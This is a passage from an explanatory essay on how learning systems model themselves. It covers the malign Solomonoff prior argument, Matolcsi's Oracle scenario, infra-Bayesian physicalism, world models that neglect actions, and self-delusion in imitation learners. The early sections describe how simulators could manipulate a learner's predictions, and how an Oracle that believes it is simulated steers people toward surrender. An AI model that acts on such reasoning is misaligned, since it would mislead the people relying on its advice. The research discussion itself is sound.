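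The gap also has a limit. Suppose that the simulators' universe is simple and that intelligent life fills it. Then the short program for that universe also supplies a definition of intelligence. A hypothesis about the real planet could run the simulators' universe as a template, look for something similar in ours, and read the data from there. If the template takes 60 bits and the search 40, finding a predictor takes 100 bits instead of 150, and the real planet's total falls to 800, which is 5 bits shorter than the simulation's. Wyeth similarly concludes that the extra description can't be much longer than the simulators' physics, so the simulation has no dramatic advantage at the start. A different choice of universal computer could also reverse a 5-bit lead.

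### What the simulators would have to manage

Wyeth lists further conditions. The simulators' universe has to be simple and produce intelligent life without having it written in. Life probably also has to appear early, because specifying a very late moment may take many bits, although Xu notes that some enormous numbers have short descriptions. The inhabitants need a strong desire to influence other universes and a great deal of computing power. They may also have to coordinate with rival simulators. Our universe has to be computable and preferably simple, and we have to be able to work out what the simulators want.

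Unlikely choices by a civilisation add few bits to the simulated hypothesis. If one civilisation in a thousand took an interest in influencing other universes, the hypothesis would need 10 more bits. Competition between universes might also add little, since Xu suggests that a hundred of them could each intervene with a probability of 1%, which would add fewer than 7 bits for each. The conditions on physics are harder to meet. If the simplest universe that produces life quickly takes 400 bits to specify instead of 60, the simulation in the table becomes far less probable than the alternative.

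The simulators also have to guess where the program reads its output. They can't find out by experiment, because nothing in their universe depends on the output. Xu answers that they can write the same message in many places. The rule that reads a camera on Earth is long too, and nobody placed the camera there to make the rule short. The simulators could therefore choose locations badly and still end up with a shorter rule than the camera's, although how badly is also unknown.

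The simulators also lose influence over time. A simulation that departs from the truth at a given moment has to include a description of that moment, and fewer than 1,024 moments can have descriptions shorter than 10 bits, however long history lasts. Once those moments pass without interference, only simulations with longer descriptions remain. Wei Dai argues that the simulators could keep restarting from the true history, but a restarted simulation still has to specify a later moment. Wyeth concludes that the learner should eventually stop expecting interference. This could take many years, because the descriptions lengthen very slowly.

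Solomonoff's error bound gives little protection in the meantime. If the true source takes 850 bits to describe, the bound limits the total squared error to about 295, plus a constant. A confident false prediction adds about 1, so the bound allows hundreds of them, and the simulators may need only one. In the comments on Wyeth's post, a reader proposed relying on a version of this bound for a computable learner. Another replied that a hypothesis with goals of its own could stay within the bound by choosing when to be wrong.

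### Can they predict a learner that is harder to compute than they are?

The blogger nostalgebraist, cited in abramdemski's reading list *Malign Prior Arguments*, finds a gap earlier in the argument. The simulators live inside a program, so they can compute only what programs can compute. Because the universal prior is incomputable, they can't simulate anyone who uses it. At most they can simulate someone who uses a computable approximation.

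If the approximation includes the simulators' own universe among its hypotheses, a faithful simulation of the learner contains a simulation of the simulators, which contains another simulation of the learner, and so on. Each level runs more slowly than the one that contains it, so the simulators would produce the output that the learner reads before they could calculate which output that was.

A practical approximation would also favour fast programs, and a program that has to run until life evolves is very slow. The simulators could then influence one prior and reason about others, but they couldn't do both for the same prior.

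Defenders of the argument replied that rough predictions would be enough. One of ten experts advising a government can guess which expert the officials will trust, and exploit this, without building a copy of the government. Chess programs find good moves even if they model the opponent's later replies crudely. Reflective oracles also make mutual prediction consistent in an idealised setting. In nostalgebraist's view, such idealisations may hide the problem, because a small error can change a result completely. For example, the thin layer of air next to an aircraft's wing is a tiny part of the flow, but a theory that leaves it out gets the forces on the wing wrong.

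Even if the simulators and the learner predict each other consistently, the simulators may be unable to send a message. In rock-paper-scissors, the only stable prediction is that both players choose at random, and simulators in a similar contest with the learner could send only noise. In other situations, only two of 2^100 possible messages might be consistent with everyone's predictions, and settling on one of those two would convey a lot of information. Nobody has produced a formal model that shows which case applies. The objection therefore weakens the claim that simulators could steer a particular decision, but the plain hypothesis still incurs a complexity penalty for locating a predictor, whether or not anyone exploits it.

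The effect of penalising slow programs is easier to estimate. The speed prior, as Xu describes it, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. If simulating our universe inside another takes a trillion times as many steps as simulating it directly, the simulation loses about 40 bits, which would nearly cancel its 45-bit lead in the table. But the program for the real planet also has to run a whole universe, so both would probably lose to rough shortcuts that predict the data without simulating any universe. Another reader of Wyeth's post made this point about induction with a strict time limit, which would exclude our own universe as a hypothesis. That reader expected the search to find another induction algorithm instead, with its own prior.

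Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". The long list of conditions supports it, but the guess is still a judgement about unknown quantities.

### The same argument without Solomonoff induction

Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, claims that the malign prior argument doesn't need Solomonoff induction. In the paper's example, humanity has built an Oracle, a highly intelligent AI system that honestly predicts the results of decisions. People ask it whether their president will approve, ten years later, of having gone to war with a neighbouring alien civilisation or of having accepted its demands. War is the better choice by any ordinary calculation.

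The Oracle reasons that moments like this one are rare in reality, while a civilisation could easily simulate millions of them, each containing only an Oracle and its inputs. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation. A civilisation might run such simulations to influence real Oracles that reason the same way. The Oracle estimates that most simulators have values closer to the aliens' than to ours, and would show it an approving president if it recommended giving in. So it predicts that the president will approve if it recommends giving in, and people follow its advice.

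In Matolcsi's version, simulations dominate because there are so many of them, whereas in Christiano's a single simulation can dominate because it sits in an easily described place in a simple universe. Kosoy agrees that the details of Solomonoff induction matter little, but thinks the preference for simplicity does matter. In a review posted under Xu's article, Kosoy lists three ingredients: a bias towards simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the learner's own observations and actions, and enough reasoning ability to work out which civilisations are likely to exist. On this view, a speed prior or a neural network could be vulnerable too.

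Matolcsi's Oracle has a self-model. It represents itself as a program that others might run, and its mistake is to give itself too large a role. In one scene, a farmer whose home now belongs to the aliens objects that nobody would simulate a poor farmer in such detail just to influence an Oracle. The Oracle answers that this would be a good point if the farmer existed. The farmer and the Oracle have different evidence about whether the rest of the world is real, and the people who asked for the prediction are in the farmer's position.

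Matolcsi thinks the bigger mistake was to ask for probabilities, because a decision usually matters far more in the real world than in a small simulation. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure it is in a simulation, where giving in would gain 1 unit of value, and that in the real world going to war would gain a million. The expected gains are about 1 for giving in and 1,000 for war, so the agent should act as if the world were real. But this only works if the agent cares about more than its next observations, because a system that only predicts what it will observe has no stakes to compare.

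### A world model without a privileged observer

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesian physicalism to remove the penalty for locating the learner. Infra-Bayesian methods are designed for learners without a grain of truth. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than one, and the learner chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result over that set. Kosoy's example is a sequence whose even-numbered bits follow a rule, while its odd-numbered bits follow a pattern that no hypothesis describes. An ordinary Bayesian mixture can then fail to learn even the rule for the even bits, much as joint AIXI's difficulty in predicting its own actions interfered with learning the echo. A hypothesis that specifies the even bits and leaves the odd bits open avoids this problem.

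"Physicalism" means that the hypotheses describe the universe from outside instead of from the learner's position. Each hypothesis is a joint belief about Φ, the possible histories of the physical universe, and Γ, the possible outputs of every program. The two are connected. For example, someone who runs a program on a laptop doesn't know the answer in advance but knows that the number on the screen will match the program's output.

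The learner uses these connections to find itself. A calculation called the bridge transform determines which programs a universe runs by comparing how the physical world would look under different outputs of a program. Suppose the program is the learner's own code, its input is the view of a red room, and its output is which hand to raise. If the physical world would differ depending on which hand it raises, the universe runs the learner on that input, so the hypothesis predicts that the learner will see a red room. If the world would be the same either way, there is no reason to think that the learner is in it. If the two sets of possible worlds partly overlap, the hypothesis assigns an intermediate probability to the learner being present.

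The learner then judges each hypothesis by whether the universe it describes runs the learner's code on the inputs the learner has received, so no separate rule has to pick out a camera. This also ties the learner's self-model to the effects of its actions, because a universe contains the learner only if the learner's choices affect what happens there.

The number of copies also makes no difference in this theory, because a universe either runs the learner on a given input or doesn't, so a trillion simulations count for no more than one. Kosoy points out that two servers in different rooms seem to be two copies of an AI system, but it is unclear whether one computer that calculates every byte twice, as a safeguard against errors, also counts as two.

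Kosoy illustrates the advantage with the example of a towel thrown over a robot's camera. For AIXI, the hypothesis "the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black" is only slightly longer than "the laws of physics stay the same", because blackness is easy to describe in terms of AIXI's observations. Described from outside, covering one particular camera is a very complicated event, so a learner with physicalist hypotheses would give very little weight to a law of physics that depended on it.

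Kosoy conjectures that the approach also defeats Christiano's simulators. If all learners describe the universe from outside, two with the same evidence should agree, whereas Christiano's scenario requires an AI system to conclude that it is in a simulation when the people around it have no reason to. But the theorem that would establish this is unproved. It would have to deal, for example, with a universe that runs the learner on both a red room and a green one, and so is compatible with seeing either. Removing the pointer also removes the complexity penalty for selecting one stream of data among many. A simple universe whose inhabitants ran the learner on a vast range of inputs would therefore fit almost any evidence.

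Kosoy also allows that a learner might discover physicalism for itself. AIXI can't, because a physicalist hypothesis has to include the learner's code, and AIXI has no finite code. A computable learner might, but it would still need a definition of what it means for a physical system to run a given program. The bridge transform is a proposed definition.

### What the omission costs if nobody exploits it

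If Wyeth's guess is right and simulators never gain noticeable weight, the bits needed to locate a predictor don't affect the comparison between hypotheses that describe our universe and read the data from a predictor in it, because they all need those bits equally. By Solomonoff's bound, 150 extra bits add at most about 52 to the total squared error over an infinite future.

The extra bits do affect how these hypotheses compare with models of the data alone. Suppose a program predicts camera images from patterns in earlier images, with no physics and no pointer, and takes 600 bits. The physical hypothesis in the table takes 850, so the image model starts 250 bits ahead. If the prior assumed that a predictor receives the data, the lead would be 100 bits. Either way, the physical hypothesis overtakes the image model once its better predictions have saved enough bits, which could happen quickly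 with detailed video.

Until then, the learner has no body in its best model. The image model can predict roads, faces and falling objects, but not that an anvil landing on the computer would end the data. Without the assumption, a Solomonoff learner therefore takes longer to become able to represent its own hardware, and an accident may happen first.

A preference for short descriptions is part of the cause here, because the delay arises from a prior that penalizes each bit of the pointer. The other part is the form of the hypotheses, which have to predict the data from the learner's position without assuming that a learner is there. The result can make the learner appear either less or more important. The image model leaves the learner out, while the simulators' hypothesis describes a universe in which simulators send the learner data because its decisions matter.

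The delay would be shorter for a practical learner that already has a description of the machine it runs on. Trained networks may also learn part of this information from their data, but their world models might not use it.

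## Do trained world models ignore the agent's actions?

Some trained world models respond too weakly to the agent's actions, and a few barely respond at all. Others predict the effects of actions well even where the training data hardly show those effects. Much of the evidence comes from robotics, where engineers give a network a camera image and a command and train it to predict what comes next. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls such a model "plausible" if its predicted futures keep the right structure, and "controllable" if it also predicts how actions change that structure. The survey points out that a plausible future doesn't show that the model is controllable.

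### How training can lose the command

Each training example consists of an observation s, the recorded action a and the observation s′ that followed. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its error in predicting s′ from s and a. If s already reveals what the agent is about to do, a network that ignores the action can still reach a low error.

Nam and colleagues write this failure as

T̂(s′ | s, a) ≈ T^π(s′ | s)

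where T̂ is the trained model and T^π is the average transition under the behaviour policy. The command a appears on the left but not on the right, so the prediction is the same whichever command the model receives. If an expert always takes the same action in a given situation, such a model makes no error on any recording, like the lamp model that ignored the command.

A world model is more likely to ignore the agent's actions when it learns from expert demonstrations of delicate tasks. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) observes that expert demonstrations have to be more alike the more easily a small change in action can spoil the task. A robot threading a needle, for example, can't vary its movements much. A model trained on such demonstrations "can rationally ignore action influence" and predict success whatever the command.

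### Familiar actions in unfamiliar places

Nam and colleagues built the AnyGoal benchmark to find out whether this happens in practice. They started from four simulated tasks:

- TwoRoom, in which an agent passes through a gap between two rooms
- Push-T, in which it pushes a T-shaped block into a target position
- Insert-Peg, in which an arm puts a peg into a slot
- Cube, in which a robot arm moves a cube

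The models learned only from recordings of these tasks. The researchers then tested them on eight variants with the same physics but different goals. In four variants the agent moves freely without handling an object, and in the other four it has to handle one in a new way.

For positions, angles and commands separately, at least 95% of the values in a variant had to fall where the original recordings were reasonably dense. Only the combinations of these values were unusual. In the Push-T recordings, for example, an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it. In the variant Avoid-T, the agent has to reach a corner without touching the block, so it needs familiar movements in places where the expert rarely made them.

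To test planning, the researchers used each model to compare 300 candidate action sequences in each of 30 rounds of refinement. The agent carried out the resulting sequence and succeeded if it reached the goal within 50 steps. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, for Push-T and two of its variants. In Stack-T, the agent has to lay the block over the target shape, with the block turned the opposite way.

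| Model | Push-T | Avoid-T | Stack-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 84.7 | 27.3 | 46.0 |
| DINO-WM | 74.0 | 11.3 | 40.7 |
| DriftWorld | 43.3 | 0 | 19.3 |
| IRASim | 5.3 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 84.7 | 85.3 | 32.0 |
| Three predictors given the true state | 89.3 to 92.7 | 99.3 to 100 | 54.0 to 70.7 |

The first five models take images as input. On Avoid-T, four of them did far worse than on the original task, although moving around a block is easier than pushing it into place. These four seem to have ignored their commands, but the last row suggests a different explanation.

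The three predictors in that row received exact positions and angles instead of images. They learned from the same kind of expert behaviour, and one had the same architecture as LeWorldModel's predictor, yet all three succeeded almost every time. The expert's behaviour was therefore varied enough for a network to learn how the agent moves when commanded, even in places where the expert rarely sent it. The failure on Avoid-T came at least partly from processing images. An unfamiliar arrangement of familiar objects can produce an image unlike any in training, and the network's internal representation may distort the distances the planner relies on. LeWorldModel's one-step prediction error was only 42% higher on Avoid-T than on Push-T, which also suggests poor prediction of movement was not the main problem.

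The TwoRoom results support this interpretation. In the task's variant, the agent follows a new route through positions that all appear in the training images. Over 25 steps, all five image-based models had lower prediction errors on the variant than on the original task. But planning success dropped from 89.3% to 80.7% for LeWorldModel and from 90.0% to 73.3% for DriftWorld.

Exact positions are no longer enough when the agent has to handle an object. All three true-state predictors succeeded much less often on Stack-T than on Push-T. In the variant of Insert-Peg where the arm has to pull the peg out, their success fell from 71–74% to 17–25%. Their one-step prediction errors on Stack-T were 70 to 476 times those on Push-T. These ratios exaggerate the failure because the errors on Push-T were tiny, but the drop in planning success confirms that the predictors did fail.

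A wrong prediction about contact doesn't prove that the model ignored the action, since it might respond to the command and still misjudge the push. The researchers therefore also measured sensitivity to the action. They kept the observation fixed, replaced the recorded action a with each of nine alternatives a′, and averaged the change in the model's internal representation φ:

S(s) = (1/9) · Σ ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖

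In all four tasks, the models were less sensitive to the agent's actions in situations where the goal tightly constrained the expert's behaviour. They still responded somewhat, but one would expect this drop from models that partly predict the average transition. Nam and colleagues caution that low sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean a wrong prediction. For example, an agent pressed into a corner will stay there under many different commands.

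### Effects that the images don't show

Training on images doesn't teach a model to respond to a command if the images look the same with or without it. Subramanian (2026), in *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, checked for this in a simulator of soft disks and bars. Each command applies a force at some location, and the simulator samples a new command every three observations. Since no expert chooses commands to suit the situation, the recordings don't have the narrow coverage of expert demonstrations.

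Subramanian made two copies of the simulator's complete state and gave one the original command and the other a command from another episode. Subramanian then compared the simulated particles, the images, the representations of those images that the model was supposed to predict, and the model's predictions.

Of 3,000 pairs of images comparing the results of two commands after one step, 41.5% were identical, although the particles had moved differently under each command. Their positions typically differed by less than a thousandth of a pixel. After five steps, 32.7% of the pairs were still identical. A model that predicts the same image for both commands is right in these cases.

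Subramanian then looked at the 579 pairs with the most visible differences. In two training runs (seeds), the predictor's median response to the changed command was 0.5% and 2.2% of the change in the target representation, measured in squared distance. In ordinary distance, the response was about 7% and 15% of what it should have been, still far too small.

The predictor had learned to use the current state but made little use of the command. When Subramanian kept the command fixed and shifted the representation of the current state by the size of the target's change, the median change in the predictor's output was 190 and 53 times as large as when the command changed, or about 14 and 7 times as large in ordinary distance.

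Ignoring the command had little effect on the models' error. Subramanian trained four pairs of models that differed only in whether they received the command. Over ten steps, each kind of model had the lower error in two pairs. Substituting a wrong command at the moment the command changed altered the one-step error by less than 0.04%.

The small size of the effects helps explain this. For the most visible pairs, the median squared difference between the two target representations was 0.00041 in one run and 0.00014 in the other, while the models' average one-step error was about 0.077 and 0.070. Even in these favourable cases, the command's effect was only about 0.5% and 0.2% of the error that training was meant to reduce. The simulator also holds each command for three observations, so part of the command's effect can often be predicted from the current velocity.

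The study covers one small two-dimensional simulator, in which damping removes about half of an object's velocity between observations. Only two training runs include the detailed comparison. The study measures the size of the predictor's response but not whether its direction is correct, and it doesn't test planning. Retraining with stronger, longer-lasting forces would show how much of the neglect comes from this set-up.

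### Telling the causes apart

A world model could ignore actions because the recordings contain too few alternative actions, because the actions' effects are invisible, because the training loss gives those effects little weight, or because the network is biased toward a simpler rule. Several of these causes can operate at once, and they need different remedies.

Training data can cover too few actions even when no information is hidden from the model. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives the example of a boat's autopilot that steers using the same camera as the model. If the autopilot always makes the same choice in the same situation, its recordings don't show what would happen if it chose differently.

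Researchers can isolate the effect of thin action coverage by varying the recorded actions while keeping the network and the loss the same. Yang and colleagues came close to this with randomly steered driving clips. The other experiments show that thin coverage is neither sufficient nor necessary for a model to neglect actions. The true-state predictors succeeded on Avoid-T despite learning from narrow expert behaviour. Subramanian's models neglected commands even though the simulator had sampled them without regard to any task.

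To isolate invisible effects, researchers can copy the simulator's state and check whether the image changed before checking whether the prediction did. To isolate the effect of the loss, they can keep the data and network the same and change only how much each error counts, as one of the remedies described below does.

The results for the true-state predictors are consistent with a preference for simplicity, although none of these experiments varied that preference. "The agent moves by the commanded amount, wherever it is" is a short rule that also applies in places the expert never visited, like the rule in the bit-counting example that commands work in all ten rooms. How a block turns when pushed depends on its shape, its angle and the point of contact, so the rule for it is much longer. A learner that prefers short rules would therefore tend to get free movement right and contact wrong.

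But Nam and colleagues explain the same pattern without referring to simplicity. Each part of the next state may depend on only a few inputs. The agent's next position, for instance, might depend only on its current position and the command, not on where the block is. If so, and if the training data cover the relevant combinations of those inputs, the model doesn't have to extrapolate, even when the situation as a whole is new. Contact makes the next state depend on more inputs at once, so the data are less likely to cover the relevant combinations.

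The effects of the loss and of a preference for simplicity are also hard to separate in Subramanian's results. In the bit-counting example, a model that includes the action is favored once the bits it saves at each step add up to more than its extra length. If the loss makes the number of bits saved per step tiny, even a very weak preference for simplicity could keep the action out of the model for a long time. But the results would look the same if the model were just slow to learn any feature that has little effect on the loss.

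An experiment could test whether simplicity is a cause by changing the spread of a network's initial weights, as Mingard and colleagues did, to vary how strongly it prefers simple functions. It would keep the recordings and the loss fixed and measure how each network responds to altered commands. If the networks with the weaker preference responded more accurately, simplicity would be a cause. The evidence so far shows that some trained models neglect actions, but it doesn't establish that simplicity produces the neglect.

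### Exploratory data and reweighting

The most direct remedy for thin coverage is to record more varied actions. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, this reduced the mismatch between requested and generated paths by 27%. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* proposes having a robot collect data more selectively, using a reward designed to make it seek out the influence of its actions. Selectivity matters because real robots are slow and each trial is expensive.

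If the recordings contain some variation, engineers can also make better use of it. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) describes a weight for each training example:

α(x, a) = ν(a | x) / π(a | x)

Here x is the scene, π is the behaviour policy and ν is a policy that chooses evenly among the available actions. Suppose a driver brakes in 99% of the recordings of a scene and accelerates in 1%. With two available actions, ν gives each a probability of one half, so the weight is about 0.5 for a braking example and 50 for an accelerating one. Predicting the effects of accelerating then counts as much in training as predicting the effects of braking. If the driver never accelerated, there is no example to weight, and the only option is to collect one.

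A planner can't make up for the missing data by running the model more often. Averaging more simulated futures for each candidate action reduces random variation, but if the model predicts a safe outcome for every action, the average will be just as wrong.

*CAER* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reweights parts of each video instead of whole examples. Most of a typical video shows a static background, and the standard loss counts an error there as heavily as an error where a gripper touches a cup. A model can therefore greatly lower its average error without learning much about the contact.

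Their method uses the model itself to find the parts of the video that depend on the action. It removes the action from 10% of the training examples so that the model also learns to predict without it. For each of the other examples, the model makes one prediction with the action and one without it, starting from the same noise. The parts of the video where the two predictions differ most receive the most weight in the loss. The weights average 1 within each clip, so the clip's total weight stays the same.

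Fang and colleagues compared this with the standard loss on four tasks, keeping the data, the starting network and the length of training the same.

| Task | Standard loss | Action-effect weighting | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (robot manipulation) | 57.66 | 61.79 | 7.2% |
| RoboTwin (two-armed robot) | 62.35 | 63.13 | 1.3% |
| Camera control | 0.6412 | 0.6614 | 3.2% |
| PoseAnything (moving figures) | 0.7422 | 0.7746 | 4.4% |

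Since only the loss changed, the gains show that how the loss is weighted affects what a world model learns. They are weaker evidence that the models follow actions better, because each score in the table averages several measures, many of which concern how the video looks. On LIBERO, the largest improvements were in the consistency of content between frames, though trajectory accuracy also rose, from 0.811 to 0.848. On RoboTwin, trajectory accuracy fell from 0.278 to 0.261 and instruction following from 0.693 to 0.686. For camera control, one of the trajectory-following scores fell from 0.621 to 0.547.

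The method also depends on the model having already learned something about the action. If a model makes the same prediction with and without an action, comparing the two can't locate the effect that the model is missing. Early in training, the standard loss often did better, and the new loss overtook it only later. Fang and colleagues note that their comparison is not an intervention in the sense of do(A = a), because both predictions are based on noisy video that already contains traces of what the action did.

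### Objectives that require the action

An inverse-dynamics objective adds a second training task, in which a network uses the representations of two consecutive observations to predict the action taken between them. The representations therefore need to keep whatever the action changed.

The Sensorimotor World Model in the AnyGoal results has this objective and otherwise largely shares LeWorldModel's architecture. Both succeeded in 84.7% of the Push-T tests, but on Avoid-T the Sensorimotor World Model reached 85.3% and LeWorldModel 27.3%. This is the largest improvement among the remedies with measured results. The objective may not account for all of it, because the Sensorimotor World Model also uses one past observation instead of three and lacks a term in LeWorldModel's loss that controls how its representations spread out.

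The Sensorimotor World Model's advantage disappeared when the agent had to push the block. On Stack-T, it succeeded 32.0% of the time, compared with 46.0% for LeWorldModel. In a variant where the agent has to push the block away from its target, it succeeded 50.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for LeWorldModel. Evidently, a model that preserves information about the action won't necessarily predict the action's effects on other objects.

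If the expert is completely predictable, a network can meet the inverse-dynamics objective by predicting the action from the situation alone, without using what changed, just as a world model can predict the next observation without using the action. The objective therefore still needs recordings with some variation in what the expert does in a given situation.

Counterfactual training uses recordings of different actions taken from the same starting state. *OneWorld* (He, Ding and Yang, 2026) trains a video model on groups of such recordings, in which an agent pushes a cube, pushes a rope or pours water. A second network estimates the scene's hidden properties, such as friction and mass, from each action and its predicted outcome. Training penalizes the video model if its predictions for different actions imply different properties, such as a slippery table for one push and a rough table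 for another.

The researchers fitted a simulator to each predicted future separately, then fitted a single simulator to all of them. The extra error from using a single simulator measures how much the predictions disagree about the world. On average, the new method reduced this extra error by 84.3% compared with the same kind of video model without it. For the cube, the extra error fell from 0.0225 to 0.0036. An existing method that directly constrains how predictions respond to different actions reduced it to 0.0144.

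A small gap doesn't mean that a model responds strongly enough to actions. If a model predicted too little movement after every push, its predictions could be perfectly consistent with one another but describe a heavier cube. Ordinary prediction error would reveal that mistake. Counterfactual training made the predictions much more consistent, but it reduced prediction error for the cube by only about 2%.

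### Agents that can't do without action effects

An agent that is good at many things can ignore its actions only to a limited extent. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently varied set of goals must encode an accurate model of what its actions do, even if its designers never gave it a separate world model.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

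- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its rules don't change.
- The agent can reach every state from every other and observes the state completely.
- The agent follows a deterministic policy that depends on its goal.
- For every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. Let P be the true probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

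|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is one half and the agent falls short of the best possible success rate by at most 10%, the bound is about 0.11 for goals of up to 50 steps and 0.03 for goals of up to 500. Longer goals require a more accurate model because small errors about each step add up.

The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices alone. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that is easy to illustrate. Suppose a door opens 72% of the time when a robot pushes it. The robot has nine tries, and it can aim for the door to open exactly six times or exactly seven times. Its first action shows which it has chosen. Seven is the more likely result, so a competent robot chooses seven. It also chooses seven over eight. These two choices are optimal only if the door's chance of opening is between 70% and 80%, and more tries would narrow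 the range.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. But the agents had learned from a random policy's actions, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the training data come from a predictable expert.

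The theorem is consistent with the failures on AnyGoal because it applies to agents that already succeed at a wide range of goals. A planner that uses LeWorldModel fails at most of the goals in Avoid-T. The theorem rules out an agent that ignores the effects of its actions yet is competent at varied goals with many steps. Training on expert recordings can still produce a system that performs well on the expert's task and badly on others, and the theorem doesn't predict how often this happens.

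The conclusion does not hold for agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can behave optimally without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities. It only has to know which action is best for each immediate goal, not how likely that action is to work.

The bound is also loose for rare events. With goals of up to 50 steps and the same 10% shortfall, it allows an error of about 0.007 for an outcome with a probability of 0.001. An agent could therefore be good at many tasks even if its world model leaves out the small chance that a certain manoeuvre causes a crash.

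Lu and colleagues object that no realistic agent is equally reliable at everything. They prove that if a policy of a common simple type is suboptimal, its relative success rate falls below any fixed level on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore give a separate guarantee for each transition, which requires competence only at goals that depend on that transition. With P at one half, 50 steps and a 10% shortfall, their bound is about 0.04, compared with 0.11 for the original theorem. An agent may thus have an accurate model of the actions its successful plans rely on but a badly wrong model of others.

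The theorem concerns the effects of actions and doesn't imply that the agent models itself. The agent must encode the probability of the next state given the current state and an action, but the action is an outside input, as it is for AIXI's hypotheses. If the state includes the position of a robot's arm, the model has to cover how commands move the arm, but it needn't represent the computer that issues them. The robot in the radioactive room had a perfect model of what its commands did there, yet it still expected to seal the valve on every visit. Richens and colleagues add that their result shows only that the policy contains the transition probabilities, not that the agent uses them to plan.

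## What goes wrong when a model treats its own actions as evidence?

A model can also treat its own actions as stronger evidence than they are. The learner in the puzzle of the two boxes does this when it mistakes its own blind choice for the expert's. If the expert is sometimes wrong, the false confidence builds up over several choices. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind the left or right door. A model learned from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and picks the correct door 90% of the time. The model now has to imitate the expert without knowing where the prize is, and it picks left at random.

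If the model interprets this choice as it would interpret the expert's, its probability that the prize is on the left rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If it has to choose again before any door opens, it picks left with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

although it has learned nothing. Every repetition adds more false support.

| Times the model has picked left in a row | Probability it gives to the prize being on the left | Chance that it picks left again |
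|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.890 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.899 |

After many choices, the model is almost certain which door has the prize, but it is wrong half the time. Like the expert, it mostly picks one door and picks the other about one time in ten, but the door it favors is unrelated to where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

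### Updating only on observations

Let θ stand for a hypothesis about where the prize is, a for an action and o for the observation that follows. The two ways of updating are

own action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

own action as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "proportional to". They differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would choose a if θ were true. That factor belongs in the calculation when the expert acted, but not when the model did. With the second formula, the probability of left stays at 0.5 until a door opens.

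The second formula follows from a general rule about interventions, which *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) calls the truncated factorisation. The rule starts from a joint distribution written as a product of factors, one for each variable given its direct causes, and removes the factor for any variable that someone sets from outside.

Applying the rule requires knowing the causal order. Suppose a host waits for the choice and then usually puts the prize behind the chosen door. Choosing left now makes the prize more likely to be on the left, so intervening on the choice also gives a probability of 0.9. Records of choices and prizes can look identical in the two games, so a learner can't tell from the records alone which update is correct.

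Later observations may not correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a learner choosing among five slot machine arms, where one arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the learner's model picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. These figures determine how much a single pull changes the odds that the chosen arm, rather than another given arm, is the best.

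| Result of the pull | Change in the odds if the choice counts as evidence | Change in the odds if only the result counts |
|---|---|---|
| The arm pays | × 18 | × 3 |
| The arm doesn't pay | × 2 | × 1/3 |

If the learner counts its own choice as evidence, even a losing pull doubles the odds in favour of the arm it pulled. A learner that keeps pulling one arm therefore becomes more confident in it, no matter how often that arm loses.

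The simulations, three runs of each kind with 20 rounds per run, fit this calculation. When choices counted as evidence, one learner pulled a bad arm 19 times, although it paid only 5 times. Another pulled a different bad arm in four of the last five rounds, none of which paid, and the third settled on the best arm. When only the results counted, all three learners tried several arms, and 14 of their last 15 pulls were on the best arm.

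Ortega and colleagues note that self-delusion matters little when observations reveal the hidden fact. If the doors were glass, the prize would be visible before the model chose, and both formulas would give the same answer.

### Language models and their own mistakes

In a conversation, a language model's own words are its actions and the user's words are its observations. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer replies that the menu has tacos instead, and the assistant agrees. When the customer asks again, the assistant goes back to cheeseburgers because it still treats its earlier statement as evidence about the menu.

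Counterfactual teaching is a training method proposed to prevent this. The model samples an action and continues from it. An expert who knows the hidden fact then reveals what they would have done in that position, and the model is penalised more the less probability it gave to the expert's action. Over many tasks, the model learns that its own past actions carry no information about the hidden fact.

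The expert has to be available during training, because recordings can't replace the expert. If the model picks left where the recorded expert picked right, the recording doesn't show what would have followed. Adding more recordings doesn't solve this problem, because another recording that begins with left may come from a round in which the prize was somewhere else.

Language models do react to their own earlier output. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list that paired words with numbers. At each turn, a model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The larger the share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the history contained no errors, so the length of the conversation explains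 only part of the decline. Larger models were no less affected by earlier mistakes, but models that reasoned at length before answering were unaffected.

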